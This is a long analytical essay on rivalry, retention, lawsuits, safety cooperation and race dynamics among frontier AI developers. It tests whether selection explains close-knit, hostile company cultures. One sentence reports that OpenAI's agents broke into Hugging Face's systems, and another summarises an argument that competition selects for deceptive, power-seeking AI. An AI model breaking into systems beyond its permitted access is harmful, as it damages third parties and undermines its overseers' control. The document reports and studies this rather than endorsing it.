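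The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, an investment firm, which in 2025 put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. These estimates from career data are a rough guide at best. People can also stay for reasons unrelated to their colleagues. For instance, Google DeepMind has held some British staff to contracts that bar them from joining a competitor for up to a year after leaving. California doesn't enforce such clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can change employers much more easily than one in London.

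Pay rules can also affect cooperation within a firm. In December 2025 OpenAI dropped its requirement that new employees work for six months before receiving any of their shares. The change was meant to let people take risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before receiving shares. It should make it easier for new employees to help a colleague with an uncertain project, but they also give up less by leaving early.

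By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left the company. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, left in late 2025 to start a company based on a different approach to AI, so his departure was partly due to a disagreement over strategy.

Some employees explained publicly why they left. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT and criticised them in the *New York Times*. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, left the same week with a letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions. A month later Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement with the US Defense Department.

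These resignations are evidence of conflict, but they could leave a company more united even if no one's norms change, because the people who disagreed most have gone. Similar sorting occurred in Bandiera and colleagues' experiment, where the best fruit pickers ended up in the same teams.

### Shares in the company

Employees of AI companies often own shares, which gives them a common stake in how the company does. Fore (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees and was aiming to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion. Its leaders reportedly worried that AI workers were putting money before the mission, and the company added a question about this to its job interviews.

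Suppose 2,500 employees own a tenth of a company worth $2 trillion, in equal parts. Each has shares worth $80 million. But if one of them makes an extra effort that adds $1 million to the company's value, her own shares gain only $40. Shares therefore do little to solve the free-rider problem in a company of this size, although they may give people a feeling of common purpose.

An employee who owns $80 million of her company's shares has a strong reason to avoid damaging the company. If she revealed a safety problem and the company lost 1% of its value, she would lose $800,000. Owning shares may make an employee a better colleague, but it also gives her more to lose by warning the public.

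Anthropic's founders have unusually equal stakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says the seven founders have roughly equal holdings, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's share at about 2%. Under the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the founders jointly control just over half the votes on most matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. At SpaceX and Meta, by contrast, special shares give a single founder great voting power.

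Equal stakes may help founders get along, but one company isn't enough to show this. People who already trust each other may also be more willing to divide a company equally. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta own shares in businesses that earn most of their money from advertising, so their stakes are weak evidence of how well any one AI team works together.

### Disagreement among those who stay

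Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports for the news site Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. There is also a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use.

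Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

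This is good evidence that people within each company disagree about its most important decisions. It is weaker evidence about how many employees are worried, because the sources were anonymous and were not a random sample. It also doesn't show that colleagues are unwilling to help each other, since two engineers can disagree about whether to release a model and still fix each other's code.

Open disagreement could be a sign of trust, since people who expect punishment for dissent usually keep quiet. But employees would have less reason to take their concerns to a journalist if they trusted their leaders to act on them. The report therefore suggests a lack of trust between staff and executives more than between colleagues.

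In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were trying to join a union, partly because they objected to the sale of their technology to military customers. They were cooperating closely with each other, but against their employer's policy. Whether people are loyal to their company, team or profession matters for a theory of competition between firms, and a single measure of "cohesion" would mix all three.

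### Competition or spite?

Spite means accepting a loss in order to inflict one on someone else. It is hard to identify because most acts that hurt a rival also bring the company something it wants. One test is whether the act would still have left the company better off if the rival had lost nothing by it.

Recruitment usually counts as ordinary competition under this test, because the company gets a researcher. But suppose a researcher would add $60 million to Meta's profits and Meta pays her $100 million. The offer makes sense only if Meta also gains at least $40 million from her absence at a competitor, or if Meta has overestimated her value. Outsiders don't know what a researcher is worth to either company, so they can't tell whether a high offer is spiteful.

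#### Withdrawing access to models

In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. At the end of July, Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access and accused OpenAI staff of breaking its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's.

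Both decisions lost Anthropic some sales but avoided helping a competitor, which is a normal commercial reason to turn down a customer. Anthropic also said that OpenAI could keep its access for safety tests and for comparing models, an exception Anthropic would be unlikely to make if it wanted to do as much harm as possible. But Windsurf's customers also suffered, even though they weren't competing with Anthropic.

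#### Lawsuits

Lawsuits are easier to follow, because courts publish their decisions. Three of the most prominent pitted Musk or his companies against OpenAI:

| Who sued whom | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk against OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a business | In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case |
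| xAI against OpenAI | OpenAI obtained trade secrets through former xAI employees | In June 2026 a judge dismissed the case and did not allow another amended complaint |
| X Corp. and xAI against Apple and OpenAI | Their agreement to put ChatGPT on iPhones harmed competition | In September 2026 the two sides resolved the claims against Apple, while those against OpenAI continued |

Musk helped found OpenAI, later left, and then sued it. According to Semafor, he alleged that Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers attributed the lawsuit to sour grapes over the success of ChatGPT. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Fortune (2026) reports that the verdict was unanimous and that the judge had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. PBS reports that Musk called the verdict a "terrible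 precedent" and promised to appeal.

Before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm and not to him. This suggests he may have been defending a principle, but he also owned a competitor, and a victory could have disrupted OpenAI's plans to go public. He may also simply have wanted Altman to lose. The lawsuit is consistent with all of these motives, and he may well have had more than one.

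The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets. xAI had already revised its complaint once, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay a million dollars of its legal fees, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. A million dollars matters little to companies of this size, but a reputation for seeking legal fees may discourage future lawsuits. Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets only days before, so Musk's company is not alone in bringing such cases.

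In the antitrust case, X Corp. and xAI sought billions of dollars. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that a judge let the case proceed in November 2025. A month earlier, he had scheduled a four-week trial to start on 19 October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025). A lawsuit that could win billions, or free a company from a harmful contract between its competitors, can be worth bringing for ordinary reasons. *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that the dispute with Apple ended first and the case against OpenAI continued.

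Five companies form ten pairs of rivals, but all three lawsuits involve the same pair. The history between Musk and Altman, which began years before xAI existed, explains this better than competition alone. If competition were enough to make AI developers hostile, the lawsuits would probably be spread across more pairs.

#### Insults and elections

Executives also attack each other in public. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots, just as OpenAI was introducing it. Altman called them dishonest. The campaign cost Anthropic money and was unpleasant for OpenAI, but it also promoted Claude to millions of people, so it was a familiar kind of competition.

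Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also funded opposing political groups. Brockman is among the main donors to Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than 100 million dollars and opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Each side would presumably want its preferred laws even if they didn't affect the other company. But a law can also hurt one developer more than another, and donors have no reason to mention this.

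Little of this record is clearly spiteful. In the experiment by Goette and colleagues, Swiss officers paid to punish outsiders even though their platoon could not benefit. AI developers could nearly always benefit from the harm they do, which makes their motives harder to judge but doesn't reduce the harm.

### Help between rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them but also got more wrong.

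Anthropic and OpenAI each let the other look for faults in its models and publish them, and Anthropic reported a result favorable to OpenAI. But the tests required little of either company and both learned something useful, so they don't show that either would make a large sacrifice for the other. The results came out about four weeks after Anthropic had ended OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, so two companies can evidently cooperate on safety while refusing to help each other commercially.

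The Frontier Model Forum makes some of this cooperation permanent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. xAI was not among these six. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. Such sharing leaves few public traces when it works, so it is hard to know how much the members tell each other.

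Individual employees have also supported a rival. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply chain risk. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI had made an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Altman later admitted that this looked opportunistic.

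The staff defended a competitor while their employer took over some of its business. This may be easier in AI than it was in the Swiss Army, where people outside a group stayed outside it for the whole course. A researcher at OpenAI may have worked at Google, have friends at Anthropic and expect to change jobs again. Frequent job changes make it harder for a company to keep its own norms, but they may also make its rivals seem less like enemies.

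AI developers also do business with their rivals. According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns a direct competitor, about 1.25 billion dollars a month until 2029 for computing power, although Musk had publicly called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". The same source puts Google's stake in Anthropic at about 14%. Such ties make it more expensive for a firm to harm a rival, though they don't prevent it. If Google did something that cost Anthropic's shareholders a billion dollars, it would bear about 140 million of the loss itself.

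### An agreement to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called on the whole industry to slow down for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' main claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That month, senior employees of several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing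 down alone and asked governments to support a worldwide effort.

That pressure resembles a public goods game between developers. Suppose a developer loses 30 points by slowing down, and the added safety is worth 10 points to each of four developers, including itself. A developer that slows down alone ends up 20 points worse off. If all four slow down, each gains 40 and loses 30, so each ends up 10 points better off. But a developer would do better still, gaining 30 points, if the other three slowed down and it didn't. Public promises to slow down help only if the developers can trust or check each other.

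The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together how much competition there should be. They do not object to a company that decides on its own to slow down, or to companies that ask the government for rules or an exemption. Their objection is serious because cooperation between firms can come at the expense of everyone else. In the long experiment by Friedman and colleagues, firms that had competed fiercely eventually learned to collude, and in a real market their customers would have paid higher prices. An agreed slowdown could similarly protect the companies' profits while the public waits longer for useful products.

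On the other hand, people who are not customers are outsiders too. If faster development would endanger many people, an agreement that makes a subscription less valuable could still be good for the public. The plaintiffs' lawyer also says that AI could kill everyone, but he thinks the danger comes from leaving safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, but companies may make similar decisions independently. Four executives who endorse the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies, without necessarily taking part itself. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the work could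 begin without an antitrust exemption. President Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met all six companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds January dates for control standards and reviews by company boards.

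A shared deadline reduces each company's fear of being the only one to spend time on safety. But the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so a company that misses a deadline risks mainly embarrassment. The companies also hire their own auditors. An auditor who hopes to keep a client worth millions may be lenient, unless someone checks the audits or the client can't freely replace her. New York's vehicle inspection stations similarly passed polluting cars more often when drivers could easily take their business elsewhere.

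### A selected record without a baseline

Journalists write about what they can find out and what readers want to know. A lawsuit produces public documents and a famous plaintiff, whereas a researcher who warns a friend at another company about a dangerous flaw produces neither. Suppose companies harm each other 10 times in a year and help each other 90 times, and reporters learn of 8 of the harmful acts and 9 of the helpful ones. Nearly half of the reported acts would be harmful, although only a tenth of all the acts were.

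Confidentiality can bias the record in the other direction. Companies may settle disputes privately, and former employees who still own shares have a reason to stay quiet. The bias also differs between companies. Musk and Altman attract attention whatever they do, while Google DeepMind and Meta are parts of large corporations where a dispute over AI is one story among many, so a shorter list of incidents at these two companies doesn't show that they treat people better.

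It is also unclear how much hostility would count as a lot. Technology companies sued each other over departing engineers long before ChatGPT. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company, accused Uber of stealing its plans for self-driving cars, and they settled the next year. A lack of hostility between employers can also be bad for workers. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid 415 million dollars to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit each other's staff. By that standard, Meta's expensive offers were good for workers, even though they upset the companies that lost staff.

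These are only examples, and no one seems to have counted such acts across industries in a way that allows a fair comparison. A useful baseline would record lawsuits, staff moves and joint safety work for each pair of competitors per year, in AI and in other industries with a few large firms, such as aircraft or medicines. It would also have to cover years when competition was weaker. AI developers both harmed and helped each other in 2025 and 2026, but the record can't show whether they are more hostile to each other than other companies are, or whether competition has made them so.

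## Whether selection explains how AI developers behave

Suppose two AI developers have equally good researchers and data centers, but people at the first share their results early, rescue each other's failing experiments, and see the other company as an enemy that must not win, while people at the second guard their results and don't much mind which company wins. The first company will probably pull ahead and attract more money and staff, while others copy it or fall behind. Eventually all the leading developers could be close-knit internally and hostile to each other without anyone planning it.

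Several people have argued for parts of this hypothesis, but nobody seems to have argued for all of it.

### Similar arguments

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. He expects competing companies to adopt whichever AI systems serve them best, including deceptive and power-seeking ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise predicts that competition between developers will determine which characteristics of AI systems become common. But both works are about AI systems, not company cultures. A developer can copy a model exactly and release several generations in a year, but it can't copy a culture exactly, and the industry has had few generations of companies. Selection could therefore be strong among models but weak among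 the companies that make them.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even if all of them would prefer to invest more. Their argument is about incentives, so it doesn't require any company to fail. Trust between developers is one of five factors they think would help companies cooperate, and hostility would damage it. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. Telling developers that only hostile companies survive could similarly make them more hostile.

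*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a very powerful AI between teams that may be hostile to each other. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

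If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1. With µ = 1 and an enmity *e* of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Teams take more risks when there are more of them because each is less likely to win, and a team's carelessness affects the chance of disaster only if it wins.

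Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their model can't show whether hostile teams win more often. Extending it to two teams with different levels of enmity, again with µ = 1, gives these results:

| Enmity of A and B | Safety of A and B | Chance that A wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.68 and 0.78 | 60% | 28% |
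| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The more hostile team takes fewer precautions because it minds losing more, so it wins more often. Selection could act on this advantage. But the advantage exists only where skipping precautions helps a team win, and it doesn't depend on how teammates treat each other.

The closest argument to the full hypothesis is in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), by a former Anthropic employee. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier partly by not trusting others to lead. This gives the company an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because a kinder view would make its own speed harder to defend. Employees who see themselves as altruists have a personal reason to think the same way. Zarkesh is describing motivated reasoning, which could make a company hostile to its competitors without any selection,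 and the letter is only one person's account of one company.

Other writers connect cohesion with success. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, attributes part of Anthropic's efficiency to a "mission-obsessed culture". Huxiu's *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026) calls that culture the hardest part to copy. Yegge also writes about the company's rise in *The Anthropic Hive Mind*, but describes his essay as hunches. None of them says that hostility to rivals helped.

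Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that, contrary to the pessimists, the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for tools that also make a product more useful, but less so for precautions that delay a release.

### Few companies and few failures

Selection needs a population, and Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) count ten major developers, including Chinese ones, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Under Traulsen and Nowak's rule, for selection to favor a norm among five groups of up to 5,000 people, the norm's benefit would have to be more than 1,001 times its cost. That number isn't encouraging, though it is only a rough indication because the rule describes groups that split when they are full.

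None of the five companies described in the previous section has gone bankrupt. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and SpaceX absorbed xAI in 2026, but neither deal involved a close-knit, hostile developer driving out a friendlier one. Smaller developers have been less secure. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, and in early 2026 the young company Thinking Machines lost researchers to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) points to the larger pay packages at established companies and the greater risk of holding shares in a new one. These advantages come from capital and would help a rich company whatever its norms.

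Selection can also work through differences in growth, which are large among AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports Zeki Data's estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. If three companies of equal size grew at these rates for two years, the fastest-growing company's share of their combined staff would rise from a third to more than half.

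But a company that grows this fast may struggle to pass on its norms. If its staff grows by 152% in a year, at least 60% of the people there at the end of the year joined during that year. In the earlier example of two firms, nearly all the gain from selection disappeared when recruits kept their old habits. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), former employees and others told Nolan that the company, which now has more than 5,000 staff, has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

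### Whether norms differ, last and travel

Developers differ in their stated norms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Eight scored 10% or less for risk culture, but scores for encouraging staff to speak up varied widely, with Anthropic and G42 arguably making the strongest commitments. However, written commitments may not match what people do, and the ratings don't measure whether colleagues help each other.

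It is also doubtful that the norms last. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on more capable models at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see a push towards self-improving AI as desirable. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. A former Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products. Both companies adapted while staying in business.

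Models of AI races often assume that developers copy whoever is doing best. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats developers as players who can take precautions or skip them and move faster. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives the conditions under which copying spreads unsafe conduct even though it is worse for the group. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, its formulas imply that this happens when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Each developer in these models is a single player with no staff, so the models can explain how recklessness spreads between developers but not cohesion inside them.

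*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which paired players reacted to their rivals within a few rounds. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but increased their risk of a setback. A rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development next. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

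These results come from exploratory analyses, after the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Still, they show how a race could become reckless without selection or hatred between competitors.

Staff move between companies, mostly in one direction. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the Zeki figures. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. A growing company with valuable shares would attract people whatever its culture, so this may not be cultural group selection through migration, although it looks like it. Nobody seems to have measured whether the newcomers' habits change. If they don't change, this much movement would make the companies more alike.

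### Computing power or team spirit

Selection can spread a norm only if the norm affects which companies succeed. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated that the computing power used in training accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance.

Lasting differences between developers explained 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on which models the researchers compared. Culture may account for some of that share, but the share also includes the effects of better data and training methods. Even within one developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. Company norms can hardly explain that gap, since the same company made both.

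These figures don't rule out culture, because computing power costs money and a united staff may help a company raise it. A company that keeps its researchers can make a better case to investors. But success also helps a company keep its researchers. Zeki counted 22 arrivals for every departure at Anthropic in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. The difference could reflect loyalty, rapid hiring or the prospect of a stock market listing.

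People who praised Anthropic's culture did so when the company was already doing well, and people tend to find virtues in the culture of any successful company. Huxiu also attributes Anthropic's success to its early decision to concentrate on language models and coding. Separating the effects of culture and strategy would require a company with the same culture and a worse strategy.

### Why earlier findings may not apply

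For the American survey, Francois and colleagues measured competition as the share of sales outside the 50 largest firms. Frontier AI would score close to zero on this measure and count as less competitive than chocolate manufacturing. Yet rivalry between AI developers is intense. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the rivalry between these two companies. The survey results don't show how such rivalry affects trust, because their measure of competition doesn't capture it.

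The closure model is no more helpful, because these companies have thousands of workers and their researchers can easily find other jobs. It might apply to a small team whose project the company could cancel, but such a team competes partly for resources inside the company.

The theory of relative profit applies better to AI developers, because each has few serious rivals and an early lead in AI might become permanent. But under this theory, executives would have a reason to be hostile to rivals even if their own staff disliked each other.

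### Founders, friends and recruiters

The hostility between OpenAI and Anthropic has a simpler explanation. Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted, former employees told Nolan. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. The distrust therefore predated the companies' competing products. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that this split led to the race. If so, the hostility was at least as much a cause of the competition as a result of it.

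Companies formed by people who leave old ones can also be close-knit from the start. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that researchers are leaving Google DeepMind to set up companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". These founders already trust each other, so their companies don't need a competitor to unite them. Spin-offs supply the new variety that selection needs, but they spread a successful firm's norms only if they inherit them, and Anthropic's founders rejected some of their old employer's norms.

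Like-minded people may also choose the same employer. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Huxiu describes a separate interview round to screen for people who put the safety mission first, have small egos and can handle complex problems. A company that hires this way could be cohesive even if working there didn't change anyone.

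Managers try to create cohesion too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time on company culture, which he thinks will decide the AI race (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to Huxiu, he speaks frankly to the whole staff every two weeks, and he gave his co-founders equal shares partly so that seven people could spread the culture as the company grew.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that safety cultures emerge from how people in an organisation interact, and that managers can't simply impose one. Still, founders, hiring and management together explain most of the cohesion outsiders can see at Anthropic, and they began to affect it before selection had time to.

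### What cohesion could do for safety

Precautions are easier to take when staff trust each other. A researcher whose project stops for safety reasons loses months of work, and is more likely to accept this if she believes colleagues would do the same. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying a large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI also paused parts of its model development after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear how much trust among staff mattered in either case.

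The same trust can hide mistakes. Zarkesh found it hard to notice biases shared with intelligent, well-meaning colleagues, and recognised the extent of the problem only after leaving. If few people leave a company, few get that outside view.

But employees in a cohesive company can still speak out. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers are leading a rebellion at their own companies. People who trust their colleagues may find it easier to oppose their executives together. Selection for commercial success, however, would presumably favor loyalty to the company over loyalty to colleagues or to a stated mission.

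Staff silence could also make it harder for developers to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an agreement between AI firms whose internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. If secretly speeding up gains a firm 5 points a month and the collapse of the agreement loses it 20, the firm benefits from cheating when it can keep it secret for more than four months. A company whose staff would never reveal the cheating could hide it for longer, so its rivals would have less reason to sign the agreement.

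Outside inspectors could reduce the need for trust, although Zarkesh expects ambiguous cases would still require some. Hostility would then do less visible harm, by leading each company to assume the worst about every unclear case.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Selection, adaptation and the other explanations all predict that some successful developers will be close-knit and hostile. They differ about what happens first and who changes:

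| Observation | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Companies keep their norms for years, and the close-knit, hostile ones grow faster with the same computing power | Selection |
| The same company becomes more hostile when a rival catches up, and less when the rival falls back | Adaptation |
| Recruits already share the company's norms on their first day | Sorting |
| Norms change soon after new leaders take over | Deliberate management |
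| Hostility is strongest towards the founders' former employer | Founders' history |

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. The change may provide a test of the effect of management, but several senior researchers left in the same month, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a new leader from the effect of losing them.

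Repeated anonymous surveys would be more useful. Researchers could ask staff at each developer who had helped them recently, and whether they would warn a competitor about a dangerous flaw if doing so would shrink their own company's lead. Following people who change employers would show whether they adopt their new employer's norms or keep their old ones.

Even perfect data on five companies could provide little evidence about selection. Suppose researchers ranked the companies by hostility and by later growth. If the two were unrelated, the rankings would still match exactly by chance once in 120 times, and about 12% of the time they would match with at most two pairs of companies out of order. A study of hundreds of smaller AI companies, many of which will fail, would have a much better chance of detecting selection.
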